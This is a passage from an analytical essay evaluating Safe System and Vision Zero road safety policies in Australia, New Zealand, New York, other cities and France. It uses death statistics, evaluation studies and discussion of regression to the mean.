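Australia based its national strategy for 2011 to 2020 on the Safe System, which it had adopted in 2004. The target was to cut deaths and serious injuries by at least 30%. Deaths fell by about 23%, from roughly 1,430 a year between 2008 and 2010 to 1,100 in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons blamed governments for lacking commitment to their own strategy.

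The strategy for 2021 to 2030 is more ambitious. It aims to halve deaths and cut serious injuries by 30% from their 2018–2020 levels, on the way to zero by 2050. Deaths have risen every year since it began. The figures below come from the National Road Safety Data Hub's *Key figures for September 2026* (2026).

| | Road deaths | Deaths per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,129 | 44 |
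| 2022 | 1,182 | 45 |
| 2023 | 1,252 | 47 |
| 2024 | 1,291 | 47 |
| 2025 | 1,306 | 47 |
| 12 months to September 2026 | 1,334 | 48 |

Population growth accounts for about half of the 16% rise in Australian road deaths between 2021 and 2025. The pandemic also made 2021 a low starting point, but deaths in 2025 were still about 15% above the 2018–2020 average of roughly 1,140. To reach half that average by 2030, Australia would have to cut deaths by about 15% a year.

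Pedestrians and cyclists accounted for almost half of the increase in annual deaths between the 12 months to September 2022 and the 12 months to September 2026. Pedestrian deaths rose from 149 to 198 and cyclist deaths from 33 to 54, while driver deaths rose by only 4%. Fatal crashes on roads with limits of 50 km/h or less increased from 137 to 199. Barriers between opposing lanes would do nothing about the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, although country roads still have the highest death rates.

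### The 2018 inquiry

Australia's federal government ordered an inquiry into the first strategy after deaths rose in 2015 and 2016. Woolley, Crozier and colleagues (2018), in *Inquiry into the National Road Safety Strategy 2011-2020*, called the past decade an "implementation failure". Speeds on rural roads were still too high for cars to protect their occupants in a crash, and a car travelling at the default urban limit could kill or seriously injure a pedestrian. Road authorities continued to build roads with inherent safety problems. Many local councils lacked the capability to carry out the action plan, and nobody had a realistic proposal for helping them develop it.

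Part of the problem was Australia's federal system. National strategies tended to contain only what every state would accept, with little accountability for delivering them. Woolley and colleagues recommended a cabinet minister for road safety and a fund of at least A$3 billion a year, about a tenth of the estimated annual cost of road trauma. They also wanted a target of zero by a set date, because they thought setting a 30% reduction target meant conceding that the other 70% might still be harmed.

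The inquiry gives good evidence that Australia did not build a Safe System, but much weaker evidence that this explains the stalled progress. High rural speed limits help explain why Australia has many road deaths, but the limits were also high in earlier decades, when deaths were falling. Woolley and colleagues admitted that they did not know why deaths rose in 2015 and 2016. Australia had no national data showing whether traffic had sped up or police had reduced enforcement. Sources disagreed about whether serious injuries were rising or falling.

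The panel's advisers included the president of the Australasian College of Road Safety and the head of an international road-rating programme, both likely to recommend more of the Safe System. Their criticisms may still be right, and they acknowledged several exceptions, including barrier programmes in Victoria and a highway upgrade in Tasmania.

The second strategy repeated some of the same mistakes. In *Report reveals scale of national road safety challenge*, the Australian Automobile Association complained that governments had not defined, or had no way to measure, three of the strategy's five targets for 2030: the 30% cut in serious injuries, zero deaths in city centres and zero deaths on the main highways. The association represents motorists, but it is hard to dispute that a target is useless for managing roads if nobody can measure it.

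### New Zealand's Road to Zero

New Zealand introduced the Safe System in Safer Journeys, its road safety strategy for 2010 to 2020. Road deaths rose from 253 in 2013 to 378 in 2018. An independent evaluation in 2015 judged the strategy's focus sound but found too little leadership and capacity to carry it out. The strategy also had no overall target. The public broadcaster RNZ (2021) reported that police breath testing became much rarer over roughly the same period, so weaker enforcement may have contributed to the rise in deaths.

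In December 2019 the government published a more ambitious successor, the Ministry of Transport's *Road to Zero*. It adopted the goal of Vision Zero and set an interim target of cutting deaths and serious injuries by 40% from 2018 levels by 2030, or 1,192 fewer casualties a year. The ministry's *Road to Zero Annual Monitoring Report 2022 Summary Factsheet* (2023) divides the expected reduction as follows.

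| Source of the reduction | Share | Deaths and serious injuries prevented in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Road improvements and speed management | 46% | 548 |
| Safer vehicles | 22% | 262 |
| Measures aimed at road users, such as policing and licensing | 32% | 381 |

Even in a strategy based on the Safe System, planners expected almost a third of the gain to come from road users. The Ministry of Transport argued for better design partly by estimating that New Zealand would still have more than 180 road deaths a year if everyone obeyed the rules. But by that estimate, perfect obedience could have prevented up to half of the 378 deaths in 2018, which also supports enforcement.

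The ministry had estimated that spending would need to rise from about NZ$800 million to NZ$1 billion a year. The transport agency, NZTA, later received slightly less than needed, NZ$2.9 billion for 2021 to 2024. According to NZTA's *Road to Zero strategy*, this put the country on course for a reduction of 30% to 35%, unless later budgets made up the shortfall.

### How much New Zealand delivered

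The Ministry of Transport's *Road to Zero Ministerial Oversight Group Quarterly Report October December 2022* (2023) lists the physical goals for 2030. The table compares them with the totals the ministry reported for 2022, the third year of the strategy.

| | Delivered by 2022 | Goal for 2030 | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New median barriers | 97 km | 1,000 km | 10% |
| Roads with speed management | 1,780 km | 10,000 km | 18% |
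| Intersections with major safety treatments | 84 | 1,300 | 6% |

At a steady pace, each share would have been close to 30%. The barrier count is also narrow. The Ministry of Transport's *Road to Zero quarterly insights report March 2023* (2023) gives a wider count of 197 km across all infrastructure projects since 2018/19, still only a fifth of the goal. Officials blamed the pandemic for some of the delays. In May 2023 the Ministry of Transport (2023) forecast 170 km of new barriers by the end of 2024, short of the original target of 300 km, and cited damage from Cyclone Gabrielle.

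New Zealand had only 2.3 speed cameras per 100,000 people, compared with 6.6 in Victoria and more than 11 in Sweden, according to *Road to Zero*, a road safety conference presentation by the programme's director (Sherritt, 2023).

Casualties fell only slightly, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Road to Zero Annual Monitoring Report 2022* (2023).

| | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
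|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 378 | 2,979 |
| 2019 | 348 | 2,858 |
| 2020 | 318 | 2,493 |
| 2021 | 318 | 2,641 |
| 2022 | 371 | 2,841 |
| Target for 2030 | Below 227 | Below 1,787 |

Pandemic restrictions reduced travel in 2020 and 2021, so the best comparison is between 2018 and 2022. The combined count fell by 5%, and the count per inhabitant fell by 9%.

### Results on the treated roads

The strongest case for Road to Zero comes from the roads where New Zealand lowered speed limits or added median barriers. Deaths fell by 30% on the Auckland roads where the city lowered limits in 2020, while they rose by 9% on its other roads. Centennial Highway, a 3.5 km stretch north of Wellington, had averaged at least one death a year. The road authority added a median barrier and lowered the limit to 80 km/h in 2005, and Sherritt reported 94% fewer deaths and serious injuries.

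Regression to the mean probably exaggerates these effects, since authorities tend to treat roads with especially bad crash records. Auckland's untreated roads are a useful comparison, but they do not remove this problem if the city chose its most dangerous roads for treatment.

The highway between Blenheim and Nelson provides a clearer example of an implausibly large effect. Sherritt reported that deaths and serious injuries fell by about 80% in the two years after speed limits were reduced, while the 110 km trip took only four minutes longer. If traffic had averaged 90 km/h before the change, four extra minutes would lower the average to about 85 km/h, and the power model would predict roughly 25% fewer deaths. Luck, regression to the mean or other changes must account for most of the remaining fall.

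A lower speed limit that barely lengthens trips will usually have only a modest effect on deaths, unless it mainly slows the fastest drivers. When the limit on Saddle Road, a 14 km route, fell from 100 to 60 km/h, the average trip took only about 50 seconds longer. Supporters of lower limits often cite such small delays, but this one was small because most drivers were already travelling well below 100 km/h and did not slow down by much.

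### The change of policy after 2023

The retreat from Road to Zero began before the election. Labour had led the coalition that launched the strategy, but in March 2023 its government narrowed speed management to the most dangerous 1% of state highways, according to NZTA's *Implementing Road to Zero*. That was about 110 km of a network of about 11,000 km, in addition to targeted changes around schools and some other places. The narrower policy was no longer a serious attempt to reach the goal of 10,000 km.

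A coalition led by the National Party took office in New Zealand after the October 2023 election. In October 2024 it replaced Road to Zero with new road safety objectives that put more weight on police enforcement. A new rule also required road authorities, by July 2025, to reverse many of the speed limit reductions made since the start of 2020.

New Zealand's road deaths fell from 371 in 2022 to about 340 in 2023 and a provisional 289 in 2024. The 2024 mortality rate, about 54 deaths per million inhabitants, was the lowest in more than a century. Deaths fell after the new government abandoned Road to Zero, but most of the higher speed limits took effect in 2025, so they cannot explain the 2024 figure or be judged by it. The economy shrank in 2024, which tends to reduce risky travel. Police had also increased breath testing by 66% in 2022, and the barriers built under the old strategy were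 still in place.

We could learn little about the effect of the higher limits from one or two years of national death counts. Suppose that New Zealand normally has 300 road deaths a year, 30 of them on roads where the limit goes up, and that mean speed on these roads rises from 82 to 85 km/h. The power model predicts 22% more deaths there, or about seven a year. But two annual national totals can easily differ by nearly 50 through chance alone. Distinguishing an increase of seven deaths a year from chance would take roughly fifty years of national totals before the change and another fifty after it.

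Looking only at the affected roads would reduce the wait to about six years on each side of the reversal, and counting serious injuries as well would shorten it further. So the reversal might cause several more deaths a year without visibly changing the national total, and a sudden jump in that total would not prove that higher limits caused it.

### Failed policy or failed implementation

Critics have a reasonable case that the Safe System failed in both countries. Australia has had it as official policy for more than twenty years and New Zealand had it for over a decade, yet deaths rose for long periods in both. Victoria's enforcement programmes worked within three years, and deaths have also fallen quickly in other countries under stricter enforcement. Supporters can excuse any bad result by saying that a government did not do enough, which makes their theory very hard to refute.

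New Zealand's figures support the claim that the government carried out too little of its plan to test whether the plan worked. By 2022 it had delivered 10% of the median barriers and 18% of the speed management it had planned. If benefits grew in proportion to the work, the ministry's model would predict 55 to 100 fewer deaths and serious injuries a year, 2% to 3% below the 2018 level. The actual fall of 5% is compatible with that prediction, but also with the work having had no effect. The Australian case is less clear, because nobody kept comparable national records of what governments built or how fast people drove.

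Poor implementation is still a weakness of the policy, because a government deciding whether to adopt the Safe System should consider what it is likely to deliver rather than what a complete system would achieve. Barriers require steady funding for decades, and many drivers dislike lower speed limits. Enforcement can lapse too, as New Zealand's breath testing did, but a government can restore it in months.

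Better records of implementation could distinguish between the two explanations. The most useful measures would be the share of traffic on roads with median barriers and the mean speed on each type of road. If these improved as planned but deaths did not fall, after allowing for traffic growth and new cars, that would be evidence against the approach. If they hardly changed, the problem would be poor delivery. Compliance with speed limits is a poor substitute for these measures. In 2022, 80% of New Zealand's rural traffic kept to the limit, a far better figure than Sweden's, but the mean speed was 94 km/h, and the Ministry of Transport considered 87% of the country's limits inappropriate for the roads.

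Researchers could also compare Australian states that implemented the same national strategy to different degrees, provided that they measured how much each state had done before looking at its road deaths. New Zealand's reversal of its speed limit reductions may offer an even better test. The government chose many roads for higher limits based on when their limits had been lowered rather than on their recent crashes, so regression to the mean should matter less than in the earlier evaluations. If casualties rise on these roads compared with similar roads that kept their lower limits, that would be good evidence that the original reductions worked.

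## New York and other cities that adopted the zero target

New York is one of the best-documented Vision Zero cities, and its streets pose a different problem from the rural roads of Sweden or Australia. Of the 299 people who died on its roads in 2013, 184 were pedestrians. Median barriers do little for pedestrians, so the city has to slow traffic or keep it away from people on foot.

### The 2014 programme

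Mayor Bill de Blasio launched the programme in January 2014, two weeks after taking office, and aimed to eliminate deaths and serious injuries by 2024. The city needed the state government's permission for some measures, including speed cameras and a lower default speed limit. The default limit fell from 30 to 25 mph (48 to 40 km/h) that November.

The state allowed speed cameras in only 20 school zones at first, then in 140 from June 2014 and 750 from July 2019, according to the City of New York's *Vision Zero Year Seven Report* (2021). The fine was $50, with no points on the driver's licence, and it applied only to drivers more than 10 mph over the limit. A driver could therefore pass a camera at 35 mph (56 km/h) without a penalty. On Hussain and colleagues' estimated curve, a pedestrian hit at that speed has a risk of death between 29% and 50%.

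By the end of 2020 New York had also built 135 miles of protected bike lanes, equal to only about 2% of its street network, and changed 468 intersections to make drivers turn more slowly. It rebuilt Queens Boulevard, a wide road known as the "Boulevard of Death", where ten or more people used to die every year. Over the same seven years the cameras produced 11.8 million speeding notices, the police wrote about 356,000 tickets for failing to yield, and 130,000 taxi and for-hire drivers took a safety course. As in the Netherlands, the results reflect both street design and enforcement.

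### Deaths by road user

The figures below come from the city's 2021 report, except those for 2021, which come from *Traffic Deaths Were High in Several Queens Council Districts in 2021* (Murray, 2022). Two-wheelers include bicycles, e-bikes, mopeds and motorcycles, because the city moved some e-bike riders from one category to another in 2019. The vehicle figure for 2021 is the total minus the other groups.

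| | Pedestrians | Riders of two-wheelers | People in vehicles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 184 | 54 | 61 | 299 |
| 2014 | 140 | 57 | 62 | 259 |
| 2015 | 139 | 36 | 59 | 234 |
| 2016 | 148 | 37 | 46 | 231 |
| 2017 | 107 | 57 | 58 | 222 |
| 2018 | 115 | 50 | 37 | 202 |
| 2019 | 124 | 53 | 43 | 220 |
| 2020 | 99 | 76 | 71 | 246 |
| 2021 | 124 | 84 | 65 | 273 |

Traffic deaths in New York stayed near their pre-2014 level through 2023, when about 260 people died, including 100 pedestrians. In 2024, the year for which de Blasio had promised zero deaths, 253 people died, 122 of them pedestrians. The total fell to 205 in 2025, the lowest since the city began counting in 1910, and 111 of those killed were pedestrians. The advocacy group Transportation Alternatives counted 206 deaths that year, which amNewYork broke down as 112 pedestrians, 21 bike riders and 73 drivers (presumably including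 motorcyclists).

NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026) reports a 31% fall in New York City's traffic deaths since the launch of Vision Zero. This figure compares 2025 with 2013, which had the most pedestrian deaths and the most total deaths since at least 2008. The fall is 25% if 2025 is compared with the 2009–2013 average of 272 deaths. It is 12% if the 2023–2025 average is used instead of 2025 alone, to reduce the effect of one good year. The 2025 record low was only one death below the city's revised total of 206 for 2018.

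Deaths were also falling before Vision Zero. They averaged 365 a year from 2000 to 2004 and 272 from 2009 to 2013, a drop of 3.2% a year. Had that pace continued, there would have been about 217 deaths in 2018, almost exactly the average for 2017 to 2019, and about 178 in 2024, far fewer than the recent average of 239. By this standard, the programme did not speed up the decline before the pandemic, and the city did badly afterwards.

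New York's record looks much better when compared with the rest of the country. Route Fifty's *A decade in, pedestrian deaths dip under Vision Zero* (2024) reports that the city had as many deaths in 2023 as in 2014, while deaths elsewhere in the country rose by 30%. If deaths in New York had risen at the same rate, the city would have had almost 80 more in 2023. This is probably a better comparison than the old trend, which doesn't account for the nationwide rise in reckless driving after 2020. But it is still imperfect, because New Yorkers drive much less than other Americans and 2023 was an unusually safe year for the city's pedestrians.

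### Two-wheelers

The long decline in road deaths did not extend to people riding two-wheelers. SparkyData's *New York's road deaths have fallen for a generation, except on two wheels* (2026) found that deaths on e-bikes, e-scooters and mopeds never exceeded five a year before 2020, then reached 66 in 2023 and were still 38 in 2025. Nobody counts how many people ride these vehicles, so the figures cannot show whether each ride became more dangerous or there were more rides.

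Automated enforcement works badly on motorised two-wheelers. The City of New York's *Overview of Traffic Fatalities in NYC* (2024) reports that they made up 85% of the vehicles that evaded the city's cameras, because they had no licence plates. Motorised two-wheelers mostly endanger their own riders. NYC DOT's *Bicycle-Pedestrian and Motor Vehicle-Pedestrian Crashes* attributes only 12 of the 1,939 pedestrian deaths from 2008 to 2021 to collisions with bicycles.

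The pattern continued in 2026. New York police counted 151 road deaths by 11 October, four fewer than a year earlier, and the city counted 67 pedestrian deaths by the end of September, its lowest figure for those months. But *Blood on the streets* (Kim, 2026) reported that at least 18 cyclists had died by late August, against 10 in the same period of 2025. City officials can make the cycling figures look better by separating traditional bicycles from e-bikes. NYC DOT's *Mamdani Administration Announces Pedestrian Deaths at Historic Low* (2026) lists only three deaths on traditional bicycles in the first half of the year, while Transportation Alternatives counted 13 cyclist deaths in the same period.

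### What changed in 2025

A fall from 253 deaths to 205 is larger than chance usually produces. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in forty.

A congestion charge took effect that year, and NYC DOT credits it with cutting traffic by 11% in the part of Manhattan it covers. The charge cannot explain much of the fall in deaths, because Manhattan accounted for only 5 of the 48 fewer deaths, compared with 21 in the Bronx and 17 in Queens. The department points to new bus lanes, bike lanes and plazas in those two boroughs, and to a police campaign against cars with fake plates. Deaths also fell nationally in early 2025, so some of the improvement probably had causes outside New York.

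### Why the worst streets improve by themselves

Cities usually treat their most dangerous streets first, which makes sense for safety but makes the effect harder to measure. Some of those streets are dangerous every year, while others had more crashes than usual by chance in the years the city examined. The second group will improve even without treatment, which is known as regression to the mean.

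*A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci, 2018) illustrates selection bias with an imaginary city of 100 equally dangerous roads. Each road has a 10% chance of one death in any year, so about ten roads have a death in the first year. Suppose officials select those ten roads and then do nothing.

| | First year | Second year, on average |
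|---|---|---|
| Ten selected roads | 10 deaths | 1 death |
| Ninety other roads | 0 deaths | 9 deaths |
| Whole city | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |

Deaths fall by 90% on the selected roads but rise on the other ninety, and the city is no safer. Officials who looked only at the selected roads would wrongly conclude that their policy was extremely effective.

Regression to the mean can also affect city-wide figures when a city adopts a policy after a bad year. Streetsblog NYC (2014) warned in the programme's first year that it might explain some of the early improvement, because 2013 had been unusually bad. Pedestrian deaths fell from 184 in 2013 to 140 in 2014, the largest drop in the table, although the city had installed few cameras and didn't lower the default speed limit until November.

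### Correcting the estimate for New York's priority streets

In 2015 New York gave priority to about 32% of its road segments, based on where people had died or suffered serious injuries from 2009 to 2013. Pedestrian deaths on the priority roads then fell 27%, from an average of 99 a year to 72 in 2016. They rose by 20% on all other roads. Citywide, 148 pedestrians died in 2016, only 6% below the 2009–2013 average.

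To correct for selection, Auerbach and colleagues replaced the actual number of deaths before the policy with the number one would expect in an ordinary period. They first tried a formula by the statistician Herbert Robbins:

expected deaths on a segment that had x deaths = (x + 1) × (segments with x + 1 deaths) ÷ (segments with x deaths)

In New York, 632 segments had one pedestrian death in the five years and 40 had two. The expected number of deaths in the next five years is therefore 2 × 40 ÷ 632, or about 0.13, for a segment with one death, and 632 ÷ 138,142, or about 0.005, for a segment with none. Adding these up over all the priority segments gives 52 expected deaths a year instead of 99. On that estimate, the 72 deaths in 2016 would mean the policy had increased deaths by 38%.

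This overcorrects. About four fifths of the 52 expected deaths come from priority segments that had no deaths in the earlier period. The formula treats these segments like any others in the city with no deaths, even though a stretch of a busy avenue where nobody happened to die is more dangerous than a quiet street on the edge of Staten Island.

Auerbach and colleagues therefore estimated the danger of each type of road from its features. The model has roughly this form:

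log(expected deaths) = base rate + speed limit effect + road layout effect + lighting effect + city effect + …

Researchers fitted a hierarchical model to pedestrian deaths from 2010 to 2014 in twelve American cities with Vision Zero policies, and kept the 2015 data to test its predictions. A hierarchical model assumes that the effects within each group, such as the effects of different road layouts, come from a common distribution. If a layout appears in only a few crashes, the model moves its estimated effect towards the group average instead of relying only on those crashes.

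After correction, deaths on the priority roads fell by an estimated 18%, two thirds of the raw figure. Without the programme there would have been about 88 deaths that year instead of 72, so it prevented about 16 rather than 27. The 90% interval for the fall is 1% to 40%, and the estimated chance of no benefit is 4%. The corrected estimate for the other roads shows almost no change, so selection accounts for their apparent 20% rise.

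The gain on the priority roads, if it was not luck, more likely came from the redesigns and extra policing there than from the lower default limit. That limit applied across the city, so if it had caused most of the gain, the other roads should have improved too. A lower limit could still plausibly produce an 18% fall. Drivers usually slow by only 1 or 2 mph when a limit falls by 5 mph, but on the power model, slowing from 30 to 29 mph would cut deaths by 17%, and slowing to 28 mph would cut them by 32%.

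The study has only one year of results, and chance could easily have made the count of 72 deaths 60 or 85. It also assumes that danger would otherwise have stayed constant. Pedestrian deaths were rising nationally, by 9.5% in 2015 alone, so the true benefit may have been larger. Still, the correction is a good reason to distrust the raw figures cities publish about their worst streets.

### Later evaluations in New York

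Later studies partly address this problem by comparing treated places with untreated ones. *The immediate effects of vision-zero corridor upgrades on pedestrian crashes in New York* (Sehtman-Shachar, Billig and colleagues, 2024) compared upgraded streets with similar streets that the city had not upgraded. Pedestrian crashes fell by about 6% immediately after the work. This is a modest gain, but slower traffic should reduce deaths more than it reduces crashes.

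*Vision Zero: speed limit reduction and traffic injury prevention in New York City* (Mammen, Shim and Weber, 2020) found fewer injuries where the speed limit had been lowered. *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries Among Low-Income New York Residents* (Dragan and Glied, 2024) studied the whole programme by comparing the city with surrounding counties. It used records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An advantage of these records is that they don't depend on whether the police filed a report. The study's estimates imply that the programme saved Medicaid about $90 million in its first five years.

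The transportation department found 14% fewer injuries and deaths at places with new cameras than at comparison sites, which is a credible effect. The department also reports that violations have fallen by 95% at camera sites, but this figure is less useful because some drivers stopped receiving fines without slowing down. The share of camera images that the city had to reject because of the licence plate doubled between 2020 and 2023. The department also says that protected bike lanes cut deaths and serious injuries by 18% for all road users. However, it has an interest in showing that its own projects work, and because the streets were chosen for the lanes, the estimate needs the same correction as the one for the priority roads.

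Together, these results suggest gains of roughly 5% to 20% where the city made changes. Those gains are worthwhile, but the city would need a great many such changes to approach the zero target.

### Speed limits and the new plan

Since 2024, a state law named after Sammy Cohen Eckstein, a 12-year-old killed by a driver in 2013, has allowed New York City to lower the speed limit to 20 mph (32 km/h) on most streets. The city has done so on only a handful of road segments and in a handful of small neighbourhoods. Streetsblog NYC's *Increased Daylighting, Bike Lanes, Speed Limits Would Put Vision Zero 'On Steroids'* (2026) reported on a Transportation Alternatives study that found 37 pedestrian and cyclist deaths, about 75% of the total for the first half of 2026, in places where the city could have lowered the limit.

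Under the law, 96% of the city's streets are eligible. The other 4%, which have at least three lanes in one direction, accounted for about a quarter of the deaths. These excluded streets seem to be the most dangerous, and they need physical changes.

The same study found no pedestrian deaths at intersections with "hardened daylighting", which uses physical objects to stop drivers from parking where they would block the view of the crossing. But most intersections don't have it. If 3% did, we would expect only about one of the 37 pedestrian deaths at intersections to happen there, and there would be a 33% chance of none even if daylighting had no effect. Daylighting may well work, but the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that it does.

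In 2026 the city replaced its missed deadline with a new one. The City of New York's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), billed as a "reset", aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries over the next decade. It includes a commitment to 15 mph limits at up to 2,300 school sites. Removing dangerous drivers is the first of its eight goals, and safer street design is the fifth. The goals may not be ranked, but their order is closer to the older view of road safety than to the Swedish bill of 1997.

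The city's reason is that nearly half of road deaths involve a driver with no valid licence, a past suspension or several convictions. These drivers are especially dangerous only if their share of deaths is larger than their share of the city's traffic, so the traffic figure is needed too. Even if they are, narrower streets slow them too, and taking away a licence does not stop someone who already drives without one.

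### Other American cities and federal policy

Vision Zero spread quickly as a formal policy in the United States. The federal transport department made zero deaths its official target in January 2015, and ten cities announced a joint effort a year later, according to *Awareness of Vision Zero among United States' road safety professionals* (Evenson, LaJeunesse and Heiny, 2018). Cities are still joining, including Santa Clara, California, which approved a plan in March 2026 that aims for zero by 2050.

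Several early adopters did badly. Los Angeles adopted the goal in 2015 and promised zero deaths by 2025, but annual deaths rose from fewer than 200 to about 300 in 2024, while national deaths rose by only about a tenth. San Francisco promised zero by 2024 and had about 40 deaths that year, against 31 in 2014. That increase could be due to chance, but the city made no progress towards its target.

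These cases show that adopting a target does not guarantee a fall in deaths. Estimating the average effect of adoption would require a comparison group of cities without the policy, as in the synthetic control studies of Sweden. Such a study would have to allow for regression to the mean in cities that adopted the policy after a year with unusually many deaths. Cities also differ widely in what they do when they adopt the policy.

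A city's adoption of Vision Zero can be shallow. In a survey by Evenson and colleagues, 45% of the 71 road safety professionals who worked in a municipality with a Vision Zero campaign had no part in it. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if close to half of a city's specialists are not involved, the campaign is unlikely to be changing many streets. Los Angeles had this problem too, and a 2025 city audit blamed weak coordination and a lack of political support.

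Auerbach and colleagues explain why cities end up with plans of this kind. Rebuilding streets is slow and expensive, so cities put up signs, lower speed limits and send out police instead. They hope people will drive as they would on a rebuilt street, but on a wide, straight avenue most people do not.

The federal government adopted the Safe System approach in its National Roadway Safety Strategy of January 2022. The strategy keeps the goal of zero but sets no date for reaching it. It helps cities mainly through a grant programme, Safe Streets and Roads for All, funded with about $5 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law. That law covered five fiscal years, ending in September 2026.

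National deaths have fallen since the strategy appeared, after rising from 37,461 in 2016 to about 43,000 in 2021. Streetsblog NYC's *Latest Pedestrian and Cyclist Fatality Stats Are Deadly Déja-Vu* (2024) reports that deaths fell 1.7% in 2022 and an estimated 3.6% in 2023, although the number of cyclists killed reached a record in 2022. Deaths fell slightly again in 2024, to about 39,000. It is hard to credit the strategy with much of this decline, because deaths were returning from a pandemic peak and a grant awarded in 2023 might not change a road for several years.

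The United States had about 115 road deaths per million inhabitants in 2024, almost five times New York's 2025 rate of about 24. New York's rate is close to Sweden's 19, but the comparison makes the city's roads look safer than they are, because so many New Yorkers travel by subway.

### Oslo and Helsinki

Oslo had one road death in 2019, a driver who hit a fence. Helsinki had no road deaths in the twelve months to July 2025. Each city has roughly 700,000 people.

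Oslo and Helsinki both made driving slower and less convenient over many years. Oslo removed hundreds of parking spaces from its centre, closed some streets to cars, added cycle lanes and restricted traffic around schools. Helsinki has a 30 km/h limit on more than half of its streets, supported by speed cameras and narrower roads. Both cities also have good public transport. Because the changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed to road safety.

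A year without deaths also needs luck. If deaths occur independently and a city expects λ of them in a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probabilities:

chance of no deaths = e^(−λ)

chance of one death = λ × e^(−λ)

| Expected deaths in a year | Chance of none | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

If Oslo and Helsinki each had a long-run average of three road deaths a year, a result like Oslo's would occur about one year in five. A calendar year without deaths would occur one year in twenty, and a city would have a 40% chance of at least one such year in a decade. Helsinki's year without deaths ran from July to July, and the chance is higher if any twelve-month period counts. Three deaths in the following year would not mean that safety had got worse.

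Helsinki had about 30 road deaths a year in the late 1980s. At that rate, the chance of a year with none is less than one in a trillion, so luck alone cannot explain such a year, and the underlying risk must have fallen greatly.

City size also affects whether a city can have a year with no deaths. Three deaths a year among 700,000 people is about 4 per million, a sixth of New York's rate. At that rate, New York would still average about 36 deaths a year and would almost never have a year with none. The best measure of progress is therefore the average over several years, not whether a city has reached zero once.

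Hoboken, a city of about 60,000 people across the river from Manhattan, had no road deaths from 2017 to 2023, after redesigning its intersections to keep parked cars away from the crossings. At New York's road death rate, it would have had about ten deaths over those seven years, and the chance of having none would have been roughly one in 20,000. Luck alone clearly doesn't explain this record, but Hoboken should be safer than New York anyway because it is small and has few fast roads.

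### Bogotá

Bogotá, Colombia, was one of the first Latin American cities to try a Safe System policy. Humphreys (2021), in *Preventing road deaths through safe system design*, reports that the city's road deaths had fallen sharply after earlier reforms but then stayed at 500 to 600 a year for a decade, about 70 per million inhabitants. In 2018 the city began a speed programme on five high-risk main roads. It later extended the programme to ten and set a 50 km/h limit on all but three roads, where the limit is 60 km/h. Residents objected that their journeys would take longer, but a model predicted a delay of at most 14 seconds on the road with the most fatal crashes. The city also turned parts of some streets into small plazas with speed bumps, benches and cycle lanes.

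The evidence that Bogotá's programme reduced deaths is weak. An official of the World Resources Institute, which advised on the programme, cited 39 deaths in 2019, 26% below the 2015–2018 average. That number is too low to cover the whole city, so it presumably refers to some of the treated roads. The city had chosen those roads for their bad records, and the numbers are small, so regression to the mean could explain much of the fall from about 53 deaths to 39. Bogotá does show that a middle-income city can lower speeds on its main roads without rebuilding them all first, and that the policy can continue under a new mayor. However, 50 km/h is still too fast where pedestrians cross.

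## France, Spain, Britain and Poland, and the role of enforcement

The best-known road safety measures in France, Spain, Britain and Poland were cameras, fines and penalty points. Results in these countries therefore help test a claim that Safe System supporters often make, that redesigning roads cuts deaths faster than policing drivers does. Deaths fell sharply in France and Poland soon after each country announced tougher enforcement. But all four countries have also gone years with little progress, and of the four, only Poland has cut deaths faster than Sweden since 2015.

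### France's cameras and penalties

In 2001 France had 138 road deaths per million inhabitants, about twice Sweden's rate. Blais and Carnis (2015), in *Improving the safety effect of speed camera programs through innovations*, cite official figures showing that more than 60% of recorded speeds were over the limit. A driver could drive 10 km/h over the limit for more than 2,000 hours before the police caught them. Officers tolerated many offences, and many drivers never paid their fines.

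President Jacques Chirac declared road safety a national priority in July 2002. In September the government announced speed cameras, heavier penalties and new traffic offences. The main law followed in June 2003, and the first automatic camera went up on 31 October, according to ONISR (2019), the national road safety observatory. France had 1,003 cameras by the end of 2005 and about 4,100 by the end of 2013. Speeding tickets rose from 110,000 to 502,000 a month.

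The government toughened other rules at almost the same time. A timeline in ONISR's *French Road Safety Trends and Measures 1970-2016* (2017) shows that from 2003 drivers with 0.5 to 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood lost six licence points. Penalties for not wearing a seat belt also rose that year.

Road deaths in France fell 31%, from 7,242 in 2002 to 4,990 in 2005. France then began to count people who die up to 30 days after a crash, which raises the 2005 figure to 5,318, according to the transport ministry's answer to a parliamentary question (Cinieri, *Question écrite n° 107375*). Comparing 5,318 with the 2002 figure understates the fall, because the 2002 figure uses the old definition.

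### How much of the French fall came from cameras

Blais and Carnis used an interrupted time series analysis, fitting a trend and a seasonal pattern to monthly deaths from 2000 to 2011 and testing whether the level or slope changed when each measure began. They found two large drops, one when Chirac made his announcement and another more than a year later, when the cameras were introduced. For France's population of 62 million, their estimates imply about 1,270 fewer deaths a year from the first drop and 970 from the second.

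Average monthly deaths fell by 4.3 per million inhabitants, from 10.4 before the cameras to 6.1 afterwards. The published coefficients allow a rough division of this fall.

| Part of the model | Fall in monthly deaths per million | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Steady downward trend | 1.4 | 34% |
| Cameras, from November 2003 | 1.3 | 30% |
| Chirac's announcement, July 2002 | 1.1 | 26% |
| Tougher penalties for extreme speeding, from January 2006 | 0.4 | 10% |

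The announcement had already lowered deaths in the 16 months before the cameras, so its share is smaller than its full effect. The steady trend would include the effects of safer cars and better roads. Without the cameras, the later average would have been 7.4 instead of 6.1, which means they cut deaths by about 18%. An earlier analysis by the same researchers estimated a 20.7% reduction in deaths per vehicle.

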